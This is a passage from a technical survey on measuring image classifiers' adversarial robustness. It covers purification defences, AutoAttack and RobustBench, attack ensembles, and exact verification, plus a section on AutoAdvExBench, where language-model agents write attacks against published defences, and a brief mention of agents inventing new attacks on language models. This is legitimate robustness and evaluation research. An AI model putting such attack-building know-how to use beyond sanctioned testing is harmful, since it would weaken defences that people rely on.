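Many recent claims of high robustness are for purification defences, which try to remove the attacker's changes before the model classifies the image. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) builds such a defence on CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that can be compared. CLIP labels an image by finding the caption, such as "a photo of a cat", whose embedding is closest to the image's. CLIPure first adjusts the image's embedding to make it more like that of an ordinary image.

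*CLIPure* reported 91.1% accuracy for one version of its defence under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with an earlier best of 71.7%. On ImageNet at 4/255, it reported 72.6%, compared with 59.6%. *TARO* (2026) later measured 0.0% for the same version on CIFAR-10, also under AutoAttack at 8/255. A second version of CLIPure fell from 88.0% to 0.0%.

The difference came from the gradients. CLIPure purifies each image with its own optimisation steps, which depend on the pixels. The earlier evaluation left part of this dependence out of the gradient, so the attack could not calculate how its changes would affect the purification. The re-test restored the missing part and kept the same suite and radius, so the cause is clearer here than in cases where several settings changed together. The result also shows that using a standard suite does not guarantee that the attack receives usable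 gradients.

DiffPure and related purification defences have had similar problems. They add noise to an image, then remove it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a re-evaluation with full gradients that put the accuracy of diffusion-based purification at around 46.84%. *FlowPure* (2025), which also proposes a purification method, says that researchers have frequently overestimated the robustness of diffusion-based ones.

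*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a randomised model, over five points above the best earlier randomised defence it lists. The test used the version of AutoAttack for randomised models and averaged each gradient over 20 random draws. For the ensemble defence, Zhang and colleagues found that the attack kept getting stronger up to about 100 draws. This model may need a different number, but it would be worth trying more draws and an attack designed for this defence before relying on the 76.63%.

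### Re-tests by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own adjustments. Language models that write and run code may be able to make those adjustments. Carlini, Rando, Tramèr and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that measures how well language models do this.

In the benchmark, an agent receives the code of a defence and 1,000 images, and must produce attacked versions of the images within a stated radius, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 from a teaching course. The latter are real defences rewritten to be easy to read. An agent breaks a defence if its attack reduces accuracy to less than half of the accuracy on clean images.

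In the first *AutoAdvExBench* results, from March 2025, the best agent on the research defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51. In the final version, published in July 2025 (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), an agent with Claude Opus 4 broke 30%. All the agents together broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the teaching versions. Success on the teaching versions did not reliably carry over to the research defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the teaching versions, close to Opus 4's 79%, but only 13% of the research defences.

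The March results also show where the agents got stuck. The table gives the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent's results at four stages on the 51 research defences.

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Compute gradients through it | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a many-step attack work | 11 |

The agent never got the model running in the required form for 20 defences. Outdated software was a common obstacle, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. When the gradients existed but pointed the wrong way, the agent never found the right remedy, which is the hard part of an adaptive attack. An agent's failure is poor evidence that a defence is robust, because it may only mean that the code was hard to use.

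A successful attack doesn't necessarily refute a defence's published claim either, because the benchmark doesn't compare the two. An attack that lowered accuracy from 55% to 37% would count as a break only if the clean accuracy were above 74%. A defence could also count as broken under an ordinary attack even if its developers had reported a low adversarial accuracy. The benchmark's developers warn that they may have run some defences in simplified versions or with poor settings, so a success in the benchmark doesn't prove that the published method is broken.

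Researchers had already published attacks on some of the defences, and the language models might have seen these in training. Carlini and colleagues thought this had little effect at the time, because giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its results. Stronger models may make better use of such papers.

The agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the March tests. At that price, evaluators could re-test every defence whose code still runs, instead of picking only those that look weak or illustrate a point. This benchmark is already a step in that direction. Its developers searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 distinct defences with public code, but could get only 46 of them to work. The benchmark therefore leaves out most defences, and those with working code may differ from the rest.

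Developers have released much stronger models since July 2025, so the benchmark's scores probably understate what agents can do now. Agents have also begun to invent attacks. In *Claudini*, agents such as Claude Code and Codex started from more than 30 existing methods for attacking language models and found new ones that worked better within a fixed computing budget. Those experiments did not involve image classifiers.

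## Standard attack suites and leaderboards

An attack designed for one defence gives the most reliable estimate of that defence's robustness, but it takes time to design, and results from different attacks are hard to compare. A standard suite runs the same attacks with the same settings on every model. The most widely used suite is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built to run without tuning. They recommended it as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

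### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks one after another, and only images that the model still classifies correctly go on to the next attack.

| Attack | Goal | Method | Search per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic PGD (APGD) | Any wrong label | Raises the cross-entropy loss | 1 run of 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD | Nine wrong labels, one at a time | Raises the targeted difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) loss | 9 runs of 100 steps |
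| Targeted FAB | Nine wrong labels, one at a time | Looks for the smallest change that causes an error | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Any wrong label | Tries random changes without using gradients | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

The suite's two targeted attacks each target the nine wrong labels with the highest logits on the unaltered image. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong labels, so both are complete multi-targeted attacks on that dataset. Of the suite's 19 gradient-based runs, 18 have a fixed target.

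FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, treats the model as linear around the current image to estimate the boundary between the correct class and the target class. It moves towards the nearest point on that boundary and repeats the estimate. The attack succeeds if the smallest change it finds that causes an error is within the perturbation radius. Square Attack uses only the model's output scores, so misleading gradients do not affect it. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error.

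A demonstration on the *RobustBench* project page shows how accuracy falls with each attack. It uses 50 CIFAR-10 images and only two attacks, untargeted APGD with the cross-entropy loss and with the DLR loss. The model classifies 46 of the unaltered images correctly. The cross-entropy attack makes the model misclassify 19 of these, and the DLR attack makes it misclassify one of the remaining 27. The model's robust accuracy is therefore 26 out of 50, or 52%.

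The attacks run in turn, and an image that the first attack breaks needs no further search, so the amount of computation depends on the model. Scionis and colleagues counted each forward or backward pass through the network as one query. AutoAttack used 192 queries per image on a model whose accuracy fell to zero under attack, and 6,691 on a model that kept 67.8% accuracy.

### Why two of the attacks have targets

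The targeted version of FAB was chosen partly because it takes less computation when there are many classes. The untargeted version computes the gradient of every class's logit at each step, which is practical with ten classes but not with 1,000. The targeted version needs only the boundary between two classes for each target, so its computation depends on the number of targets.

The other reason was that the targeted versions were stronger. Croce and Hein ran untargeted and targeted versions of both APGD with the DLR loss and FAB on the same models. Outside MNIST, the targeted version gave lower accuracy in 35 of 36 comparisons for APGD and in 29 of 32 for FAB. The exception for APGD was the k-winners-take-all model, whose outputs are discontinuous, which makes its gradients unreliable. For FAB, two of the three exceptions were ties.

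Targeting helped APGD much more than FAB. On the 24 CIFAR-10 models compared at 8/255, it lowered accuracy by a median of 2.75 points for APGD and 0.41 for FAB. One likely reason is that untargeted FAB already estimates the distance to every class's boundary at each step, so it is less likely to move toward a class it cannot reach. The targeted versions also ran more searches (nine targets against five restarts), which may explain some of the smaller differences.

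For APGD, the gains ranged from 0.49 to 12.48 points. They exceeded six points on six models. For five of those, the developers had published accuracies more than 20 points above AutoAttack's result. An untargeted attack was therefore least adequate on models whose published robust accuracy was much too high.

Untargeted APGD was stronger than the targeted version on six of the nine MNIST models, and untargeted FAB was stronger on eight. This matches the earlier finding that MNIST networks are less linear and that attacks on them gain more from restarts than from multiple targets. Croce and Hein kept the targeted versions anyway, because Square Attack beat both on MNIST.

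### The re-test of published models

Croce and Hein then ran the whole suite on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. On all but one, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the developers had published. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. (Some published figures came from only part of the test set, which could account for small differences but not for drops of this size.)

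The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255.

| Model | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local linearity regularizer (LLR) | 52.81% | 55.70% | 52.85% | 53.28% | 60.01% | 52.84% |
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
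| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Jacobian regularization | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |

Adversarial interpolation training had the highest published robust accuracy of the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein re-tested at 8/255. Under AutoAttack, it was less robust than the much older model from Mądry and colleagues, which it had appeared to beat by more than 20 points.

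The 25 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 fall into two groups. The published accuracy was at most 5.74 points too high for 16 of them and between 11.52 and 39.97 points too high for the other nine. On six of those nine, AutoAttack's untargeted cross-entropy attack alone would have given an accuracy within four points of the published figure, so the developers' attacks had apparently missed much the same errors as this one.

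Targeted APGD alone came within 0.3 points of the full suite on 19 of the 25 models. Over all 49 models, it brought accuracy below the published figure on 45, compared with 39 for FAB, 21 for the cross-entropy attack and 17 for Square Attack. It was also the safest choice, because the accuracy it left was never more than 12 points above what the best attack left on the same model. The largest gaps for the other attacks were 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for the cross-entropy attack.

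The published figures closest to AutoAttack's results also came from multi-targeted attacks. AutoAttack's result for the LLR model was 0.03 points above the figure Qin and colleagues published, and its result for the model from Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues was only 0.27 points below their published 56.30%. No other published figure among the 25 models was within two points of AutoAttack's result.

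Croce and Hein modified the suite for defences with random components. They averaged each gradient over 20 computations and used untargeted losses, because untargeted cross-entropy worked best on these models. They left out FAB because it returns images very close to the decision boundary, where a little randomness can restore the correct classification. All nine evaluations gave lower accuracies than the developers had published, seven of them by more than 10 percentage points.

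Some researchers still test new defences without the suite. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) cite the results of this re-test but attack their own models only with the fast gradient sign method, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Their defence limits how far a small change to an image can move the network's internal representation of it. They enforce the limit on randomly sampled changes, so they describe the robustness as empirical, not certified. A multi-targeted attack could well find errors that their three attacks missed.

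### RobustBench's rules and leading scores

AutoAttack provides the standard score on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard. The *RobustBench* project accepts a defence only if it meets three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the image are generally not zero.
- It gives the same output every time for the same image.
- It does not run an optimisation loop while classifying.

The project has these rules because defences that break them often only make gradient-based attacks harder, without making the model much more robust. It makes an exception for methods with a provable guarantee. The rules would exclude most of the purification defences discussed earlier, such as CLIPure, which optimises each image's representation before classifying it.

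A model's developers can run the evaluation themselves with the project's code. Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed model. The leaderboard then shows both the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any accepted attack has reached. It ranks models by the latter, listed as the best known robust accuracy.

As of December 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and an adversarial accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack, both measured on all 10,000 test images. No accepted attack has since lowered the adversarial accuracy. The model is a 94-layer network from a 2024 paper on scaling laws, and its training data included 300 million synthetic images. Mądry and colleagues' model has an adversarial accuracy of 44.04% on the same leaderboard.

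On ImageNet at 4/255, the leading model is a version of the Swin-L transformer from the paper *MIMIR*, with 78.62% clean accuracy and 59.68% under AutoAttack. Another Swin-L is second with 59.56%. The project's ImageNet test uses 5,000 images, so the lead is six images.

Even the choice or preparation of test images seems to matter more than that. Xie and colleagues also ran AutoAttack at 4/255 on eleven of the ImageNet models, and nine of their scores were between 1.8 and 2.8 points below the leaderboard's. The second-placed Swin-L, for example, scored 57.26%, 2.3 points below its leaderboard score. Their clean accuracies also differ from the leaderboard's, so the attack is probably not the cause. ImageNet scores can be compared to the nearest point only if they come from the same evaluation.

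The leading scores are the best among submitted models that meet the rules. The newest entries in both tables date from 2024, so more recent models may be better.

### How far to trust the scores of unusual defences

The gap between the two figures on RobustBench shows where AutoAttack falls short. The gap is tiny for ordinary adversarially trained networks. Eleven of the listed CIFAR-10 models were tested by their developers with AutoAttack plus a further multi-targeted attack, which lowered accuracy by 0.01 to 0.13 points, or one to thirteen images.

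The gap is larger for networks with an unusual component. MeanSparse, for example, modifies a trained network to remove small deviations of its internal features from their averages. The table compares three such models with the networks they start from.

| Added component | Original network, best known | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the leading 94-layer network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
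| MeanSparse, on a 70-layer network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, on another 70-layer network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Under AutoAttack, each added component appears to improve the network by 1.0 to 4.7 points, but under a better attack each modified network scores below the original. The better attack on MeanSparse was still APGD, but it used a smooth approximation of the new component to compute gradients. To break the model with a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation, evaluators made adversarial images on the original network and fed them to the modified one as well.

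These results remove the evidence that the components help, but they do not prove that the components do harm. The original networks were tested only with the standard suite, and a specially designed attack might lower their scores too. If the leaderboard ranked models by AutoAttack alone, the first MeanSparse network would be in first place.

AutoAttack can issue a warning when its result looks unreliable, and the leaderboard has a column for these warnings. The column flags the neural ODE model and the k-winners-take-all model. The latter's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% after 30 restarts of Square Attack. The column flags neither of the MeanSparse networks, although AutoAttack overstated their robustness by 2.18 and 3.14 percentage points, so the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a score is right. The AutoAttack score is probably close to what any known attack would give for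 a network with standard layers and adversarial training. If a defense changes how the network computes its answer, the score is provisional until someone has designed an attack for that change.

### The case against a single radius

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis and colleagues criticise leaderboards even for ordinary models. They first object that leaderboards use a single radius. Accuracy falls as the radius grows, and it can fall faster for some models than for others. The accuracy curves of two models may therefore cross, in which case a ranking at 8/255 holds only near that radius.

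One study used AutoAttack to test 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet models at ten perturbation radii each. Under the usual L∞ limit, which caps the change to each pixel value, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the ranking as the radius varied. Under an L2 limit, which caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places.

Some of this movement is expected, because the ranking at a very small radius is close to a ranking by clean accuracy, which developers often give up for robustness. A leaderboard would have a more serious problem if two models swapped ranks just beyond the standard radius. With the per-pixel limit, Scionis and colleagues found only one such pair, on ImageNet, where one model led by 53.9% to 45.2% at 4/255 but fell behind at larger radii.

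They propose ranking models by the whole curve. For each image, they take the largest distance to an error that any model in the comparison achieves, and combine these distances into a "defence frontier". A model's score is the area under its own curve as a share of the area under this frontier. On CIFAR-10, one of the models from Gowal and colleagues is third at 8/255, with 66.5% against 67.8% for the two leaders. By area it is first, with 87.7% against 83.8% for the next model, so it must be more robust at other radii. The area does not show an evaluator who cares about one radius how a model does there, and the score also depends on which other models are in the comparison.

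### Attack frontiers and AttackBench

Their second objection is that AutoAttack doesn't show how close its result is to the worst case. To estimate the gap, they build on *AttackBench* (2024), a framework for ranking attacks. It runs every attack on the same set of robust and non-robust models under the same conditions, and scores each attack by how close it comes to the best result of all the attacks together.

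The method uses minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes an error instead of any error within a fixed radius. Each attack returns one distance per image. Adversarial accuracy at radius ε is the share of images with a distance above ε, so a single run gives the whole curve of accuracy against ε. The attack frontier is this curve computed from the smallest distance that any attack found for each image.

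Suppose two attacks find these distances, in pixel units, on three images that the model classifies correctly.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 4 | 10 | 12 | 8.67 |
| Attack B | 6 | 8 | 12 | 8.67 |
| Frontier | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8.00 |

The score, called the attack optimality index, compares areas under the curves:

$$\mathrm{AOI}(a)=\frac{c\,\varepsilon_0-S_a}{c\,\varepsilon_0-S_*}$$

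Here $c$ is the clean accuracy and $\varepsilon_0$ is the radius at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy. $S_a$ and $S_*$ are the areas from 0 to $\varepsilon_0$ under the attack's curve and the frontier. In the example, $c$ is 1, $\varepsilon_0$ is 12, and each area equals the average distance, so both attacks score (12 − 8.67)/(12 − 8), or about 83%. Used together, they score 100% because each is better on a different image.

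A score of 100% means only that no other attack in the pool did better. If image 1 has an adversarial example at distance 3 that both attacks missed, the scores stay the same. The frontier is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy at every radius, so the index measures the gap to the best known attacks rather than to the worst case.

### How the ensembles compare with AutoAttack

*AttackBench* scores attacks one at a time, and Scionis and colleagues extend it to combinations of attacks with a limited number of queries. Their pool contains several minimum-norm attacks, including a version of APGD that adjusts its radius during the search. It includes an untargeted version of each attack, with five random restarts if the attack supports them, and a targeted version for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. A targeted run succeeds if it causes any error, as in a multi-targeted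 attack.

A greedy procedure then builds the ensemble. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack raises the average index most per extra query. Scionis and colleagues used 17 models to choose ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images per model.

With the per-pixel limit, the procedure gave targeted runs almost no queries. They received none in the two smaller ensembles and 100 out of 12,000 in the largest, while restarts received 8,700. With the Euclidean limit, targeted runs received 4,700. In AutoAttack, by contrast, nearly all the gradient-based runs are targeted. But unlike AutoAttack, the greedy procedure aimed for the best average over all radii, where a few extra errors at one radius make little difference. Its rules also prevented it from giving a less likely target class more queries than a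 likelier one.

The largest ensemble's index matched or beat AutoAttack's on ten of the 13 held-out models with the per-pixel limit. Its average index was 99.57%, compared with 99.23% for AutoAttack. The comparison favours the ensemble in two ways. AutoAttack does not return distances, so Scionis and colleagues drew its curve through ten measured points. The frontier also comes from the same pool as the ensemble, so it leaves out any error that only AutoAttack found.

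At the standard radius, AutoAttack was slightly stronger than the largest ensemble, which matched or beat it on only five of the 13 models and left accuracy 0.2 points higher on average. AutoAttack was ahead on all five ImageNet models, by 0.1 to 0.9 points. It also used fewer queries, at most 6,691 per image against a budget of 12,000. The shortage of targeted runs may partly explain why the ensemble was weaker, but the experiment did not test this. With the Euclidean limit, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack at the standard radius on all 13 models and left accuracy 1.5 points lower on average.

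An evaluator comparing a new model with an established one can save computation by stopping the ensemble early, because extra queries can only lower a model's curve. If the new model's curve is already below the old one's at every radius after 4,000 queries, the remaining 8,000 cannot reverse the order under that ensemble. A better attack could still lower the old model's curve.

Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks and so cannot faithfully test defences that mask gradients. AutoAttack addresses this at least partly by including Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

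### One attack in place of four

Xie and colleagues take the opposite approach and replace the suite with a single short attack. Their probability margin attack is untargeted and maximises

$$\hat L_{\text{PM}}=p_m-p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $p_m$ is the highest probability among the wrong classes. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x\hat L_{\text{PM}}=p_y\,\nabla_x(-\log p_y)+p_m\,\nabla_x(\log p_m)$$

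The first part is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which raises all the wrong classes in proportion to their probabilities. The second is the gradient of an attack targeting the leading wrong class. With equal weights, they would sum to the gradient of the usual margin loss on logits, which ignores all the other wrong classes. Instead, their balance changes with the probabilities during the search. The attack mostly pushes away from the correct class while the model still favours it, then concentrates on a wrong class as that class catches up.

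With the same 100 steps of PGD, this loss gave lower accuracy than cross-entropy, the margin loss and the DLR loss on all 29 leaderboard models that Xie and colleagues tested. The advantage over the best of the other three averaged 1.22 points on ImageNet and was usually much smaller on CIFAR-10. Settling on one class too soon may weaken an attack more when there are more classes to choose from.

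The complete attack adds the opening phase described earlier, in which it follows only one of the two probabilities. Across the 29 models, accuracy under this attack ranged from 0.03 points below accuracy under AutoAttack to 0.37 points above. On an ImageNet transformer, it took 718 seconds, about 3% of AutoAttack's 22,328. Restarts did not help when the total number of steps stayed at 100. On six models, dividing the steps among five restarts left accuracy 0.2 to 0.5 points higher than a single run did.

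Adding targeted APGD, a multi-targeted attack, to the untargeted attack closes the remaining gap. Together, the two attacks gave lower accuracy than the four attacks in AutoAttack on all 29 models, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in a quarter of the time.

All 29 models came from near the top of the leaderboard, where most models are adversarially trained and gradients are usually informative. The probability margin has the same weakness as cross-entropy on very confident models, because both parts of its gradient almost vanish. AutoAttack's targeted DLR loss and Square Attack were designed for such models, and they exposed many of the largest overestimates of robustness in the 2020 re-test. The short attack is therefore reasonable for ranking many ordinary models with little compute, but a poor choice as the only test of a new kind of defence.

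### A test on a million images

Because each attack needed little computation, Xie and colleagues could attack one million images from the web. They started from a public collection of about three million captioned pictures, removed placeholders and icons, and then discarded outliers using a statistical measure of how typical each picture was.

These web images have no ImageNet labels, so the researchers measured "relative robustness", the share of images on which the attack does not change the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. For the five leading ImageNet models, relative robustness was above 59% on the ImageNet test images but below 19% on the web images.

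The kind of image is a more likely cause of the fall than the number of images, which made little difference. On a random sample of 10,000 web images, a hundredth of the data, the five models scored 16.3% to 17.6% under AutoAttack, almost the same as on the full set. Many web pictures probably show nothing that belongs to any of the 1,000 classes. On such a picture the model may not strongly favor any one label, so a small change can easily change its prediction, and the new label is not clearly an error. The test shows that robustness on ImageNet photographs does not carry over to arbitrary pictures, but it does not show that the leaderboard scores are wrong for ImageNet.

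Weak attacks overstated robustness here too. With the same number of steps, PGD with cross-entropy gave relative robustness figures 3.56 to 11.86 points higher than the probability margin attack. On the sample of 10,000, AutoAttack's figures were a further 0.1 to 0.8 points lower. At the measured speed, running AutoAttack on the full million would have taken about 26 days per model, compared with about 20 hours for the probability margin attack.

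## Comparison with exact verification

All the attacks in a suite can miss the same errors, so their agreement doesn't show how far they overstate robustness. A verifier works from the other side. It is a program that tries to prove that no allowed change to an image can alter a correct prediction. The share of test images for which it finds a proof is the verified accuracy, $V(\varepsilon)$. This is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper bound:

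$$V(\varepsilon)\le R(\varepsilon)\le A_a(\varepsilon)$$

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give upper and lower bounds on the robust accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 network at 2/255. The network's accuracy under PGD was 51.77%, and their verifier proved that 49.80% of the images were robust. The 1.97-point gap corresponds to 197 images that withstood PGD but were not proved robust. For 161 of them, the verifier found adversarial examples that PGD had missed. It ran out of time on the other 36, so the true robust accuracy lies between 49.80% and 50.16%.

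### Mixed-integer programming

Mixed-integer programming solves systems of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It suits networks of linear layers and ReLUs, because a ReLU is linear on either side of zero. Tjeng and colleagues use four steps to determine whether a network is robust on a given image.

1. Calculate a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ on the input of every ReLU, over all allowed changes to the image. Quick, loose estimates come first, and slower methods follow only where a tighter bound could help.
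2. Simplify the ReLUs whose inputs cannot change sign. If $u\le 0$, the output is always 0, and if $l\ge 0$, it always equals the input. Any other ReLU is called unstable.
3. Rule out every wrong class whose highest possible logit is below the lowest possible logit of some other class.
4. Ask a solver whether any allowed image gives one of the remaining wrong classes a higher logit than the correct class.

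Each unstable ReLU, with input $x$ and output $y$, needs a variable $a$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$y\le x-l(1-a),\quad y\ge x,\quad y\le u\,a,\quad y\ge 0$$

If $a=1$, the first two constraints force $y=x$. If $a=0$, the last two force $y=0$. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly, so apart from rounding errors, the solver either returns an adversarial image or proves that none exists. In most of their tests, Tjeng and colleagues limited the solver to 20 minutes per image and counted the image as undecided if it had not finished by then.

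### Branch and bound

Other verifiers start with an approximation and refine it only where necessary. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) replaces each unstable ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below it. This gives a lower bound on the correct class's lead over a wrong class. If the bound is positive, no allowed perturbation can make the network prefer that wrong class. If it is negative, the approximation may be too loose, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one where a chosen unstable ReLU's input is negative and one where it isn't. That ReLU is linear in each case, which tightens the bound.

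A network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 shows the effect of a split. Suppose that the correct class leads by

$$0.6-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$$

The lead's lowest true value is 0.1, at $x=0.5$, so the prediction is safe. The best straight-line bounds are $(x+1)/2$ above the first ReLU and $(x-0.5)/4$ below the second. Together they guarantee only that the lead is at least −0.15, which is not enough to prove safety. Splitting at $x=0$ raises the guaranteed lead to 0.6 on the left and 0.1 on the right. Both are positive, which proves the prediction is safe.

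The verifier keeps splitting until it proves every case, finds an adversarial example or runs out of time. With $N$ unstable ReLUs there can be $2^N$ cases, so on large networks it often runs out of time first.

An image is robust exactly when the correct class keeps its lead over every other class, so it is natural to target each wrong class in turn. Each lead is a difference of two logits, which a verifier can bound separately. A multi-targeted attack divides the problem in the same way, but it needs to succeed for only one class, whereas a proof has to cover all nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10. Ruling out classes early saves a lot of work. On the two CIFAR-10 networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested, step 3 removed about seven classes per image on average.

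### Errors that PGD missed

The table gives both bounds for those two networks, converted from error rates to accuracies. Both networks came from certified training, which minimises a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss on attacked images.

| Network | ReLUs | Radius | Clean | PGD | After adding the verifier's adversarial examples | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
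| Small convolutional network | 6,244 | 2/255 | 60.86% | 51.77% | 50.16% | 49.80% |
| Residual network | 107,496 | 8/255 | 27.07% | 23.48% | 22.71% | 22.40% |

On the residual network, PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 77 and at most 108 images. In both cases, about 3% of the images for which PGD found no adversarial example were certainly not robust. Most of each gap between PGD accuracy and verified accuracy therefore comes from adversarial examples that PGD missed, and only a small part from unfinished proofs.

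The gap can be much larger. On MNIST, Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact robust accuracy of four networks with the same architecture and training method but different radii. PGD overestimated it by 0.27 percentage points at a radius of 0.1, 1.14 at 0.2, 3.09 at 0.3 and 9.76 at 0.4.

They also examined which images PGD missed on these four networks, using a single random starting point for each image. PGD nearly always succeeded when the closest adversarial example was well within the allowed radius, but its success rate fell sharply when that example was close to the limit. They suggest that developers could make a network look robust under PGD when it isn't by training it to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the limit.

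PGD with one starting point is a weak attack by current standards, and restarts would probably have found some of the errors it missed. The experiment doesn't show how many of them a multi-targeted attack would have found.

### Gaps left by unfinished proofs

A wide gap between accuracy under attack and verified accuracy is not evidence of a bad attack, because the verifier may have left many images undecided. One MNIST network with only 500 ReLUs had 88.49% accuracy under PGD but 69.19% verified accuracy. The verifier found adversarial examples that PGD had missed for 2.85% of the images and ran out of time on another 16.45%. Tjeng and colleagues then set most of the network's smallest weights to zero, which hardly changed its clean accuracy. The undecided share fell to 3.23%, mainly because the verifier could now prove many more images robust.

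Wang and colleagues report larger gaps on CIFAR-10. Their table covers six networks at 2/255, tested on 200 images with 200 steps of PGD. Judging by the layer sizes, the A networks have about 0.2 million parameters and the B networks about 2.1 million. CROWN is an older verifier that uses linear bounds without splitting.

| Network | CROWN | β-CROWN with splitting | PGD | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
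| CNN-A-Adv | 35.5% | 44.0% | 50.0% | 6.0 points |
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 41.5% | 46.0% | 49.5% | 3.5 points |
| CNN-A-Mix | 23.5% | 41.5% | 53.0% | 11.5 points |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 38.0% | 50.5% | 57.5% | 7.0 points |
| CNN-B-Adv | 21.5% | 46.5% | 65.0% | 18.5 points |
| CNN-B-Adv-4 | 43.5% | 54.0% | 63.5% | 9.5 points |

On CNN-B-Adv, better proofs narrowed the gap from 43.5 points to 18.5 without any change to the attack, so at least 25 points of the original gap came from the weaker verifier. The remaining 18.5 points correspond to 37 images, and these figures can't show how many of them have adversarial examples that PGD missed.

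The two bounds are sometimes equal. In another test by Wang and colleagues, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a residual network's verified accuracy and its accuracy under PGD were both 24.8%, which means PGD had found an error on every image where one existed. For a convolutional network with about 2.5 million parameters, the bounds were 51.6% and 55.0%, so PGD overstated the network's robust accuracy by at most 3.4 points.

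### The 2026 verification competition

Verifiers have improved since 2021, but they still leave some images undecided. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes results for four CIFAR-10 networks on 10,000 test images each. The networks are a seven-layer convolutional network called CNN-7 and a wider version, each with certified training at two radii. The verifier was α,β-CROWN, a successor to β-CROWN and the winner of the competition. It had a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

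| Network | Radius | Clean | Verified | Undecided | Verified plus undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |

The last column gives the highest possible true robust accuracy. These gaps consist entirely of unfinished proofs, because the verifier settled every other image. Because of them, verified accuracy can make a comparison misleading, just as a weak attack can. At 2/255, CNN-7 leads the wide version by 5.76 points in verified accuracy, but the wide version could still be more robust.

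The competition also included SuperSimple, a deliberately simple program that runs PGD and then tries to find a proof without splitting. Because full verifiers examined the same images, its results show what PGD misses.

| Test set | Cases | Adversarial examples found by SuperSimple | Most found by any verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four networks above and two for TinyImageNet | 60 | 11 | 11 |
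| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 33 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 35 | 39 |
| Cases built to defeat attacks | 60 | 0 | 45 |

On the first three sets, PGD found nearly as many errors as the best verifier. These sets were deliberately weighted towards difficult cases. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the α,β-CROWN team, which was also competing, left out images that CROWN alone could verify. The counts therefore don't give a miss rate for a whole test set, and the undecided cases could include errors that every program missed. In the last set, adversarial examples had been deliberately placed where PGD was unlikely to find them, and it found none. Its good results on ordinary networks therefore don't guarantee good results on unusual ones.

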